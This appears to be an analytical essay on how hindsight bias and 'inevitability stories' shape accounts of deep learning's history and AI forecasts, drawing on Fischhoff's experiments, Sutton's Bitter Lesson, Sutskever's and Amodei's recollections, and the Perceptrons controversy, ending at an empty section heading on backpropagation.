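# Inevitability stories in the history of AI progress and their effect on forecasts

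## What is an inevitability story, and how can one be checked?

An inevitability story is an account of the past that makes the actual outcome seem like the only likely one, or obvious in advance to anyone who looked. People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the field's recent history as one in which neural networks were bound to win and insiders knew it. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled a 2014 slide with the claim that a big network and a big dataset guarantee success. Yet in a 2016 email he wrote that AI lacked "key ideas". The two statements may be compatible, since success at one task, such as translation, is much less than general intelligence. But someone who has seen only the slide will form a different picture of what Sutskever expected than someone who has also seen the email.

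People who estimate when more advanced AI will arrive rely on that picture. If a few insiders foresaw the last fifteen years of progress, their current forecasts deserve unusual weight. But if almost nobody did, progress in the coming years may also be faster or slower than expected.

### The technology in question

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers of these units, where later layers work on patterns that earlier layers have picked out.

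The transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, use it. Many earlier language networks processed text one word at a time. A transformer relates each word directly to the others and learns how much weight to give each one. During training, it can do this for a whole passage in parallel, which suits modern chips.

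Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each word piece in the training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and a trillion word pieces takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. The error typically falls as a small power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. The formula doesn't show what a model with a given error will be able to do.

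Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a probability estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known methods will produce AGI, given enough compute and data.

### History written backwards

Historians have argued over stories like these for nearly a century, under the name of Whig history. The Whigs were an English political party, and the original Whig histories celebrated the growth of Parliament and constitutional liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) extended the term to any history written as progress toward the present, in which people are praised or blamed according to whether they supported what later won. One of his examples is Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, which later generations saw as an early version of their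 own liberties. Butterfield thought historians should dispel that resemblance by placing the charter back in the feudal world that produced it.

*Whigs and Stories* (Jardine, 2003) traces the problem to what Butterfield called abridgement. Anyone who covers a long period of history must leave things out, and the easiest way is to keep whatever leads to the present and drop the rest. The result is a story in which one friend of progress after another overcomes its enemies. Butterfield did not doubt that science and technology progress, but he argued that nobody can explain how they do so without including the mistakes and dead ends. He also argued that change often came out of disputes between opponents, though later writers credit only one side.

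Historians of science were late to adopt the charge. At a conference in 1961 Peter Laslett, a historian of English society, objected to colleagues who searched the seventeenth century for people who were scientifically right and called the result the history of science. By the mid-1970s "Whiggish" was a common insult in the field. Jardine connects this with professional ambition, since historians of science wanted to distance themselves from the celebratory histories used to teach science. They also worried that writers who put old claims into modern terms (Aristotle's "biology", for instance) lose sight of what the claims meant at the time.

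The practice has defenders. Henry Guerlac, whose paper Laslett was discussing, replied that historians may be especially curious about the ideas that prepared the way for today's science. Jardine argues that a total ban on later knowledge would paralyse the subject. Historians could no longer use a modern diagnosis of a past person's illness or a computed position of a planet on a past night. They could hardly even describe a change, because describing its beginning means saying what had not yet happened. Jardine would give up only the hero-worship of past friends of progress and stories in which events lead to the present as if by fate.

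The same distinction seems right for AI. A historian may use today's knowledge to explain why neural networks worked so well once computers were fast enough, but it would be unfair to judge a researcher from 1995 by that knowledge, since they had only the computers and data of that time.

The history of machine learning is unusually prone to this problem because participants write so much of it. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, surveyed more than forty historical works on the field. The popular histories come mostly from practitioners, who draw on anecdotes and private correspondence and give too much weight to their own past. Historians and social scientists write mainly about datasets, politics and economics, and practitioners seldom read them. Practitioners can be right despite their stake in the story, and they know technical details that outsiders miss,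 but few trained historians have examined the popular accounts.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Self-interest is only part of the explanation, because hindsight bias also affects people who have nothing at stake. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how likely it looked before, and to misremember their own earlier estimates. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiment in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted as a classic in 2003.

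Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It described the strengths and troubles of both sides but not how the war ended. One group of twenty read only this passage. Four more groups of twenty also read a sentence that stated one of four possible endings as fact, a different one for each group. The British had won, so three of these groups were given a false ending. Every student then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

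| Ending | Average estimate, students who learned no ending | Average estimate, students who learned that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four stories and six groups of readers. In all of them, readers gave an ending a higher probability when they had been told it happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the ending's odds. Which facts the students considered relevant also depended on the ending they were told, so the same dozen facts could be made to fit any of the four endings. For example, students who learned no ending gave the fact that British officers grew cautious only after some sharp defeats a relevance of 4.28 on a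 seven-point scale. The rating was 5.78 among students told that the British won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won.

None of this proves an error by itself, because nobody can say what the true probability of a British victory was in 1814. Two further experiments avoid this problem by using other students' answers as the comparison. In one, eighty new students learned an ending and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. On average, they rated the ending 9.2 points higher than students who really hadn't known it. The Gurkha story showed almost no effect in this version (29.8 percent for a British victory against 29.4), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. In the other experiment, students guessed how fellow students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had learned an ending rated it 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had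 not. Anyone who now judges what AI researchers should have seen in 2005 is in much the same position as the students who had learned an ending.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) directly tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the researchers asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The students did not know they would be asked again. Two weeks later for some groups, and three to six months later for others, they were asked to reproduce their original figures and then say which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered higher figures than they had given. Among those whose errors leaned one way or the other, 67 percent leaned toward higher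 figures after two weeks and 84 percent after the longer gap. The effect was weak for events they believed had not happened, with 57 percent leaning toward lower figures. These percentages are rough because only about half the students attended the second session, though the researchers reached some others by mail.

The students believed that about 10 percent of the events they had given no chance had happened, but the probabilities they remembered giving showed almost no big surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that this interferes with learning. Someone who said 30 percent but remembers saying 50 will conclude that they half expected the event, and will be unprepared for the next event that looks 30 percent likely.

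The bias has wide support. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers that feature it, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business start-ups. Replications of the 1975 study have had mixed results. The replication atlas of FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists three under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants, reproduced the "answer as if you did not know" experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who were also studying depressive symptoms, did not find the effect. It seems safest to rely on the direction of the bias and to expect its size to vary widely between cases.

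According to Roese and Vohs, the better the causal story, the stronger the hindsight bias, and a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias further if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. A readily available explanation for AI progress is that computers got faster, datasets grew, and neural networks improved with both. This may well be true, but it still makes it harder to recall how things looked to someone who had not heard it.

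However, some upward revision after the fact is correct. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time and puts it back. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth gives blue. If every mix seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of blue was one half before the fifth draw, and afterwards the best estimate for any draw from that urn is four sevenths, about 57 percent. Similarly, the success of deep learning is evidence, which nobody had in 2010, that its prospects were better than most people thought at the time.

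### Inevitable, foreseeable and foreseen

People tend to confuse three claims about an outcome. It was inevitable if it would have happened in most similar histories, foreseeable if the evidence of the time justified expecting it, and foreseen if someone did expect it. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) separates inevitability from foresight with the case of a convict who escaped while out on a pass from an Oregon prison. A determinist may insist that the man was bound to escape and still deny that anyone could have known it.

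Whether an event was inevitable, whether it was foreseeable, and whether anyone foresaw it are separate questions. Suppose a footbridge falls in March because of a crack that had been growing inside an iron casting for years. Any ordinary winter would have brought the bridge down, so the fall was inevitable, but no instrument of the time could have found the crack, so the fall was not foreseeable. A retired ferryman foresaw it anyway, because every New Year since the bridge put him out of work he had said it would be down by spring. Now suppose instead that an X-ray could have shown the crack, and that a surveyor took one in the autumn but nobody read the film. The fall was then foreseeable, but the only person who foresaw it is still the ferryman, who never saw the film.

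People can also be wrong about one of these matters without being wrong about the others. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, studied political elections and found that distorted memory of one's own forecast was essentially uncorrelated with the impression that the result was foreseeable. A further study separated distorted memory from the impression that the result was necessary. Roese and Vohs think the components are more closely tied, and that a person who feels "I knew it would happen" will also tend to feel that it had to happen, though they call the evidence sparse. Either way, finding out whether a researcher really predicted an outcome does not show whether it was certain or a matter of luck.

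### Checks on a claim of foresight

People cannot remove the bias just by trying. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes an experiment in which researchers told people about it, cited earlier results and asked them to compensate, without success. Documents are more useful, so the first thing to check about a claim of foresight is whether it rests on a dated record, meaning an email, paper, survey answer or registered forecast that its author finalized before the outcome was known. These records have faults too, because people write to funders, rivals and recruits with a purpose, and later events can affect which old emails come to light, though not what they contain.

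Even a dated prediction is weak evidence of foresight if it was vague. Its success is stronger evidence the more likely it was to come true for someone who understood the subject than for someone guessing. If nine out of ten plausible futures would satisfy a prediction, a guesser gets it right 90 percent of the time and a perfect forecaster 100 percent, so its success hardly distinguishes the two. If only one in twenty would satisfy it, success can favour the forecaster by twenty to one. "Neural networks will be important" is close to the first kind, while a prediction that a named method will work on a named task by a given year is closer to the second.

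Checking an inevitability story also requires looking for what the same person got wrong, including errors of timing and method by people who were right about the general direction. The ferryman was right once in perhaps twenty years, but anyone who hears only about the last New Year will think he can predict the future. A whole field can produce the same illusion. If a thousand researchers each pick one of ten approaches at random, about a hundred will pick the one that succeeds, and those are the people interviewers later seek out.

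The number of specialists who expected an outcome mainly helps show whether it was foreseeable. If most specialists with the same evidence expected something else, the evidence may have been too thin, they may have misread it, or the person who forecast correctly may have known something they didn't. One correct forecast isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Surveys from the time help, because the people who are now remembered were seldom typical. The Center for the Study of Intelligence recommends that anyone reviewing a past failure also ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the information available. For example, if neural networks had stalled in 2012, a historian would now be searching papers from the time for warnings. If those papers contain many warnings, the success was less foreseeable than it looks.

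These checks provide little evidence about whether a result was inevitable. Judging that requires other evidence, such as whether separate groups arrived at the same method independently and how much the result depended on particular funders, chips or datasets that might not have been available.

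## How do the people involved tell the history of deep learning?

The best-known histories of deep learning come from people who helped develop it. Most are informal, such as a short web essay, an award speech, or a few answers in a podcast. These people disagree about which insight was decisive, and they are often more cautious than those who repeat their accounts.

### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential telling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton used four cases to argue that, in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

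In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and Sutton writes that they were poor losers, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play that way. The same thing happened in the board game Go about twenty years later. Researchers first tried to use human knowledge to avoid search, and succeeded only when they combined search with learning, by having the program play against itself to learn how to judge positions.

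The third case is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in human knowledge. The last case is computer vision, where researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features until deep networks replaced these methods.

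Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a program, and it helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. The underlying cause is the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation may then overtake one that can't, even if it started out worse. Researchers tend to overlook this because computation looks roughly fixed over the few years of a typical project.

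Sutton does use the word "inevitably", but about the supply of computation. The essay doesn't single out neural networks, and its examples include wins for search in chess and for hidden Markov models in an early speech recognition contest. Someone who accepted the lesson in 1997 would have had reason to doubt hand-built expertise, but little reason to prefer neural networks to bigger searches or simulated evolution. The essay doesn't mention language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. We also can't tell from the four cases how often the pattern fails, because Sutton picked them as prominent examples of it. A fairer test would follow every problem on a list of those open in, say, 1980.

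The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that human ingenuity was still needed and had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, can recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture because their designers made them apply the same small filters at every position. Brooks also described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. He argued that fixing this with more labelled pictures would also build in human knowledge, since people have to supply the labels. His other points were mostly about the resources needed for computation: only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers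 needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

The point about design holds up well as history, and even Sutton's paragraph on vision mentions that modern networks use convolution. The reply did worse as a forecast. Brooks called the growing cost of training unsustainable, but companies have since paid for far larger training runs. Language models also avoid much of the labelling, because the next word of a text can serve as the label. When he wrote the reply, Brooks had just attended a two-day workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, where he found that designing structure for a task was more in vogue than Sutton's view. That is one person's impression of one meeting, but it suggests that the lesson was still in dispute in March 2019.

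Sutton is unsure whether language models fit the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that the internet holds a limited amount of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he would count that as another instance of the lesson. So both the success of language models and their replacement could count in its favour. The lesson rules out a lasting victory for hand-written expertise, but it was too vague for anyone in 2019 to predict from it that language models would work so well. Their success surprised Sutton, who told Patel that "language seemed different". He also described the lesson as an observation about one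 seventy-year period, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

Retellings of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" tend to narrow its claim. In rough notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen describes the winners as methods that use brute-force computation, a phrase Sutton had attributed to the losing chess researchers. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* defines scaling in AI as training larger models on more data with more compute. The article cites the 1997 chess program as an example, but the program doesn't fit that definition because learning played little part in it.

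### A slide from 2014

Ilya Sutskever's version is better documented than most. In 2024 the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave an award to a paper on translation he had written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le ten years earlier. In his award talk, Sutskever went through slides from his 2014 presentation, and his comments on them appear in an unofficial transcript, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*.

One slide presented a "deep learning hypothesis" that a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. The argument is that biological neurons are so slow that they have time for only a few steps in sequence. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, it should be possible to copy the relevant connections into a network with a few layers. The hypothesis specified ten layers because that was what researchers knew how to train. A critic on the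 Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, calls such theorizing simplistic and fanciful. Even if the argument is sound, it covers only quick acts such as recognizing a face, so it gives no reason to expect a network to prove a theorem that takes a mathematician a week.

According to the concluding slide, training a very big network on a very big dataset guarantees success. Sutskever said in 2024 that this was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, and that "if one is charitable" it describes what then happened. Charity is needed because the claim, as he recounted it, didn't specify a size, task or date. If a large network had disappointed in 2017, a believer could have replied that the network or the dataset was still too small.

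Sutskever also said that some of the 2014 work was wrong. The team had put each layer of the network on its own graphics processor (GPU), which made training 3.5 times faster with eight GPUs, but he now considers this unwise. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), one of the word-by-word designs that transformers have since largely replaced. He argued that the approach he was being honoured for would soon reach a limit, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on.

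In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever divided the recent past differently, calling 2012 to about 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to research, with much bigger computers. This fits awkwardly with the 2014 slide's guarantee that scale would succeed, since six more years of research came before the age of scaling. Researchers may still have had to find out what to scale, and the transformer did come from those years. If so, the slide was right about the general direction but did not specify most of the steps.

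Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning research, has recalled that scaling up neural networks was controversial around 2010. He has reason to be proud of how the argument turned out because, as he wrote in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Sutskever is his former postdoc and Le is his former PhD student. Still, his recollection is evidence against the idea that the value of scale was obvious.

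### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, describes a gradual discovery. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he said that he formed his views on scaling between 2014 and 2017. He began AI research in Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where he was asked to build the best speech recognition system he could. He tried more layers, longer training and more data, and saw consistent patterns, which he at first assumed held only for speech. Then Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn", and over the following years he saw the same patterns in robotics and in the video game Dota. Amodei called his start "almost like beginner's luck" and said that his obsession with the subject may have been random. Because of these links, Ng, Sutskever and Amodei are not independent witnesses, and their agreement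 is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

Amodei wrote the idea up in a document he calls "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown it to only a few people and hadn't published it, though he probably should "for historical reasons". No public copy seems to have appeared since, so what we know of its contents comes mainly from his memory. He has said it listed seven factors and has named them in two interviews. In the second, *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Patel asked him what the scaling hypothesis had become.

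| Factor | As recalled in 2023 | As recalled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Amount of compute | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, including a broad distribution |
| Length of training | No | Yes |
| A suitable training objective | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetries (a structure that suits the data) | Yes | No |
| Numerical stability | Yes | Yes, as the sixth and seventh factors |
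| A factor he had forgotten | Yes | No |

The lists mostly agree, but the later one omits symmetries, and this matters. Amodei used the term to mean that a network works badly if its structure doesn't suit its data. Convolution suits images, for example, while LSTMs have trouble using anything far back in a text. Patel suggested that the hypothesis underrated better algorithms, because LSTMs would never have led to Anthropic's Claude 2, and Amodei answered by pointing to symmetries. Without them, the hypothesis is closer to his 2026 summary, in which clever techniques don't matter very much.

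Amodei has described *The Bitter Lesson* as essentially the same hypothesis as his own, yet Sutton names symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Between 2023 and 2026, Amodei's recollection of his hypothesis became more like Sutton's more famous essay. Ordinary forgetting would explain this, since he had already forgotten one of its seven factors by 2023.

The date is uncertain too. In 2026 Amodei placed the document in 2017 but said GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, "had just come out", and OpenAI didn't release GPT-1 until June 2018. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether he had written the document just before or just after the transformer paper, which appeared in June 2017. He also told Patel that Sutton's essay came "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better than 2018. When he mentioned GPT-1, he may have been thinking of the period when his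 colleague Alec Radford was still working on it, which he also dated to 2017.

None of this suggests bad faith, since people easily misdate an event by a year after eight or nine years, and Amodei volunteered his uncertainty. But the year affects what the document would prove. If he wrote it in early 2017, he had not yet seen the transformer paper. If he wrote it in the summer of 2018, he had seen GPT-1, which he told Patel was what really convinced him about language, because it could do many other tasks with a little further training.

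Some outside evidence supports the general picture. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in the news outlet The Information, reports that Amodei used to write memos at OpenAI on a computer with no network connection and hand out printed copies. That fits a document few people saw. The profile also reports that before OpenAI began to train GPT-3, his safety team feared the model might reach AGI, and that this fear delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. The team clearly took scaling seriously, but it overestimated GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which fell far short of AGI.

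Amodei's confidence seems to have varied as well. He told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, but also that he gave it about a 50 percent chance when he first saw the scaling "back in 2019". In 2023 he said that in 2020 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might use resources more efficiently than further scaling. These statements are consistent, since a person can hold a hypothesis for years without being sure of it, but they do suggest that he was making a bet.

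### What the insiders are supposed to have known

Popular versions of this history leave out most of this doubt. A typical example is *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, a June 2026 essay by Andrews, the head of a web development company. The essay is poor evidence of what happened inside the laboratories, but a good example of how such stories work. Andrews notes that Google paid more than $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, when it had no product, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. He reasons that nobody makes such bets on a hunch, so the investors were either reckless or had access to something other people lacked. He concludes that insiders had "mathematical proof that scaling worked", along with demonstrations far beyond anything public.

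There was no proof that scaling would work. A scaling law only summarizes measurements, and Amodei told Patel in 2023 that scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" without a satisfying explanation. But betting on scaling without secret knowledge wasn't necessarily reckless. An investor who sees one chance in ten of a fiftyfold return may sensibly buy, even though they will probably lose the money.

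Andrews similarly uses the later careers of the transformer paper's eight authors. All eight eventually left Google, which he takes as a sign that they understood what they had built and bet their careers on it. But one co-founded NEAR Protocol, a blockchain project, and another co-founded a company that designs RNA molecules. A third joined OpenAI only in 2021. Their choices look more like the varied careers of talented people than a shared bet on language models.

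The essay also treats the same knowledge as both privileged and public. In its account, insiders knew something others didn't, yet the published papers alone were enough to act on. These two claims can't both fully explain the outcome. If the papers were enough, it is unclear why most specialists who read them drew a different conclusion.

### How the stories become tidier

The people giving these accounts all start from the approach that won and pick out its ancestors. Amodei told Patel that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was perhaps the first person who really knew that scale would work, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil may have vaguely known it too. But when Amodei read Kurzweil around 2005, he thought the AI of the day was nowhere close. By the time he spoke to Patel, he was judging the same books with knowledge of how AI had developed since. Butterfield objected to later readings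 of Magna Carta because they relied on hindsight in the same way.

Histories of deep learning tend to leave out the same people's failed bets, although the people themselves often mention them. Amodei told Patel that he had been right about some things but, with theoretical pictures of the future, "wrong about most things", and that being right about a tenth of them already puts someone far ahead of many others. OpenAI's founders also considered other routes in their emails from 2015 to 2018. In Andrews's essay, by contrast, hardly any insider expects something that fails to happen. Andrews writes that when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, learned from the match that he was on schedule. Andrews bases this on a description Hassabis gave later.

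People who tell these stories also merge a general hunch with a specific forecast. In 2014 a researcher could easily have believed that bigger networks with more data would do better at translation, and still have been astonished by what came later. The claim that improvement will continue through many further tenfold increases in compute is stronger. Stronger still is the claim that predicting text will produce general abilities, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2020. Forecasting when a model will write working programs requires even more than that belief.

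Amodei emphasized this distinction himself. In 2023 he told Patel that a model's average prediction error was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while particular abilities, such as arithmetic or writing code, were very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day. He called his own record of predicting when the models would take off commercially "terrible". In 2026 he told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't have predicted the specific direction of code. Because the phrase "scaling worked" covers all these claims at once, the insiders in Andrews's account seem to have known far more than Amodei says he did.

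## Were neural networks wrongly abandoned and bound to return?

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network. The oldest inevitability story in AI, as usually told, is that this book led researchers to abandon a correct idea, which then had to come back. *The Perceptron*, an article for general readers from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), cites scientific rivalry as a key reason the idea took nearly half a century to show its power.

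Much of the evidence about the episode comes from the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed participants in 1989 and studied their papers from the 1950s and 1960s. His findings in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) fit the story badly.

### What a perceptron can compute

Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron in the late 1950s. It had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, 512 "association units" that each took input from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Only the weights between the association units and the output units could change. An output unit switched on if the weighted sum of its incoming signals exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights solved a task, his training procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

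For some tasks, however, no such setting exists. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 is at most *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* is more than *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* is more than *t* |
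| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* is at most *t* |

The two middle rows require *a* + *b* to be more than 2*t*. Because *t* can't be negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is more than *t*, which contradicts the last row.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the other weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, either input alone turns the output on. Both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

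Researchers knew all this long before 1969. Liu (2024) points out in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks without loops can compute any logical function. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer. He thought several layers were the most attractive way forward, but added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt himself listed fifteen open problems in 1962, and called separating a figure from its background one of the two most baffling.

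Minsky and Papert proved how severe the limits were. They assumed that each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture, since a unit with input from the whole picture could do the entire job by itself. They showed that a perceptron can compute whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives input from every point. This task, called parity, extends exclusive-or to many inputs. Determining whether a figure is all in one piece is also hard, because at least one unit must receive input from more points as the picture gets larger.

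They had a simpler proof for machines whose units each take input from only a small circle of the image. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave it in two pieces. Because no unit's circle covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the sum simply add. If each change alone raises the sum enough for the machine to output "connected", both together raise it even more, so the machine wrongly outputs "connected" for the figure with both changes. This is exclusive-or again, with the two changes as the inputs.

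Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but they don't cover networks with several trainable layers. The pair wrote only a short passage about such networks, giving their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and calling it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that they had mistaken a provisional model for the final one. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

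### Why the laboratories left

By the time the book came out, two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had a good rule for training one layer and wanted a rule for training two. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, the one-layer rule worked very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, so the group switched to working on those. Widrow dated the change to 1965 or 1966, when his colleague Marcian Hoff left for Intel. Intel didn't exist until 1968, so he must have misremembered something, but the group did publish work on the antennas in 1967.

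The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), ran out of money for its network machine around 1966. One of its members, Nils Nilsson, had written in a 1965 book that no one knew an efficient way to train both layers. The group turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach its members the programming language LISP, then built a mobile robot called Shakey.

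Rosenblatt carried on and planned a machine that would see, hear and speak, but he couldn't raise the money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that his attempts to raise it had failed well before the book appeared. The office could give around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions, but ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. The growth of American science funding also slowed from about 1965. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, so he had little time to answer the book.

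These dates largely clear the book of blame, but not Minsky, who had argued against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen, who worked on the SRI project, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert later admitted that there was hostility behind the research, and that he and Minsky were motivated partly by the belief that money was being wasted on neural networks. But Widrow and Nilsson both said they had been unable to train a second layer, which would have been a good reason to leave the field even without opposition from rivals.

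Olazaran and Liu explain the decline differently. Olazaran follows a rule from the sociology of science that historians shouldn't explain the end of a dispute by the winner's technical superiority, because the dispute itself decides who counts as superior. He therefore emphasizes money, allies and rhetoric. The rule guards against Whig history, but makes it hard to give a failed experiment its proper weight. Liu argues that neural networks died in the 1960s because of technical limits to scaling them up, and revived in the 1980s when backpropagation, a method for training multilayer networks, removed those limits. Olazaran's own interviews seem to support Liu on why the groups left the field. Olazaran is more convincing on what happened next, when people began to treat the fact that nobody could train these networks yet as proof that they couldn't work.

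### First a victory, then an injustice

According to the official history of the debate, the book *Perceptrons* had shown that researchers had to give up neural networks. Olazaran's 1996 article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that this version arose because symbolic AI was establishing itself and needed legitimacy. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, wrote in 1976 that the absence of specific competing hypotheses was evidence for their own. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". In *Between the Booms*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh recalls finding that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

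After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, their supporters could use the same story as a grievance. Papert now protested that the AI community had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, he complained that the standard history cast him in a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale. Minsky had boasted of the book's effect when neural networks were out of favour, but he reportedly expressed regret about it at a 1988 conference on neural networks.

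The deep learning side still tells the story. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the book helped trigger the first "AI winter", a slump in funding in the 1970s. But the slump hurt symbolic AI too. Shakey lost its funding, and Britain cut robotics research after a critical report in 1973. Unmet promises by both sides seem a better explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1958 newspaper report that Rosenblatt expected the perceptron to be the first device to think like a human brain. It also quotes Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

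### The several inventions of backpropagation

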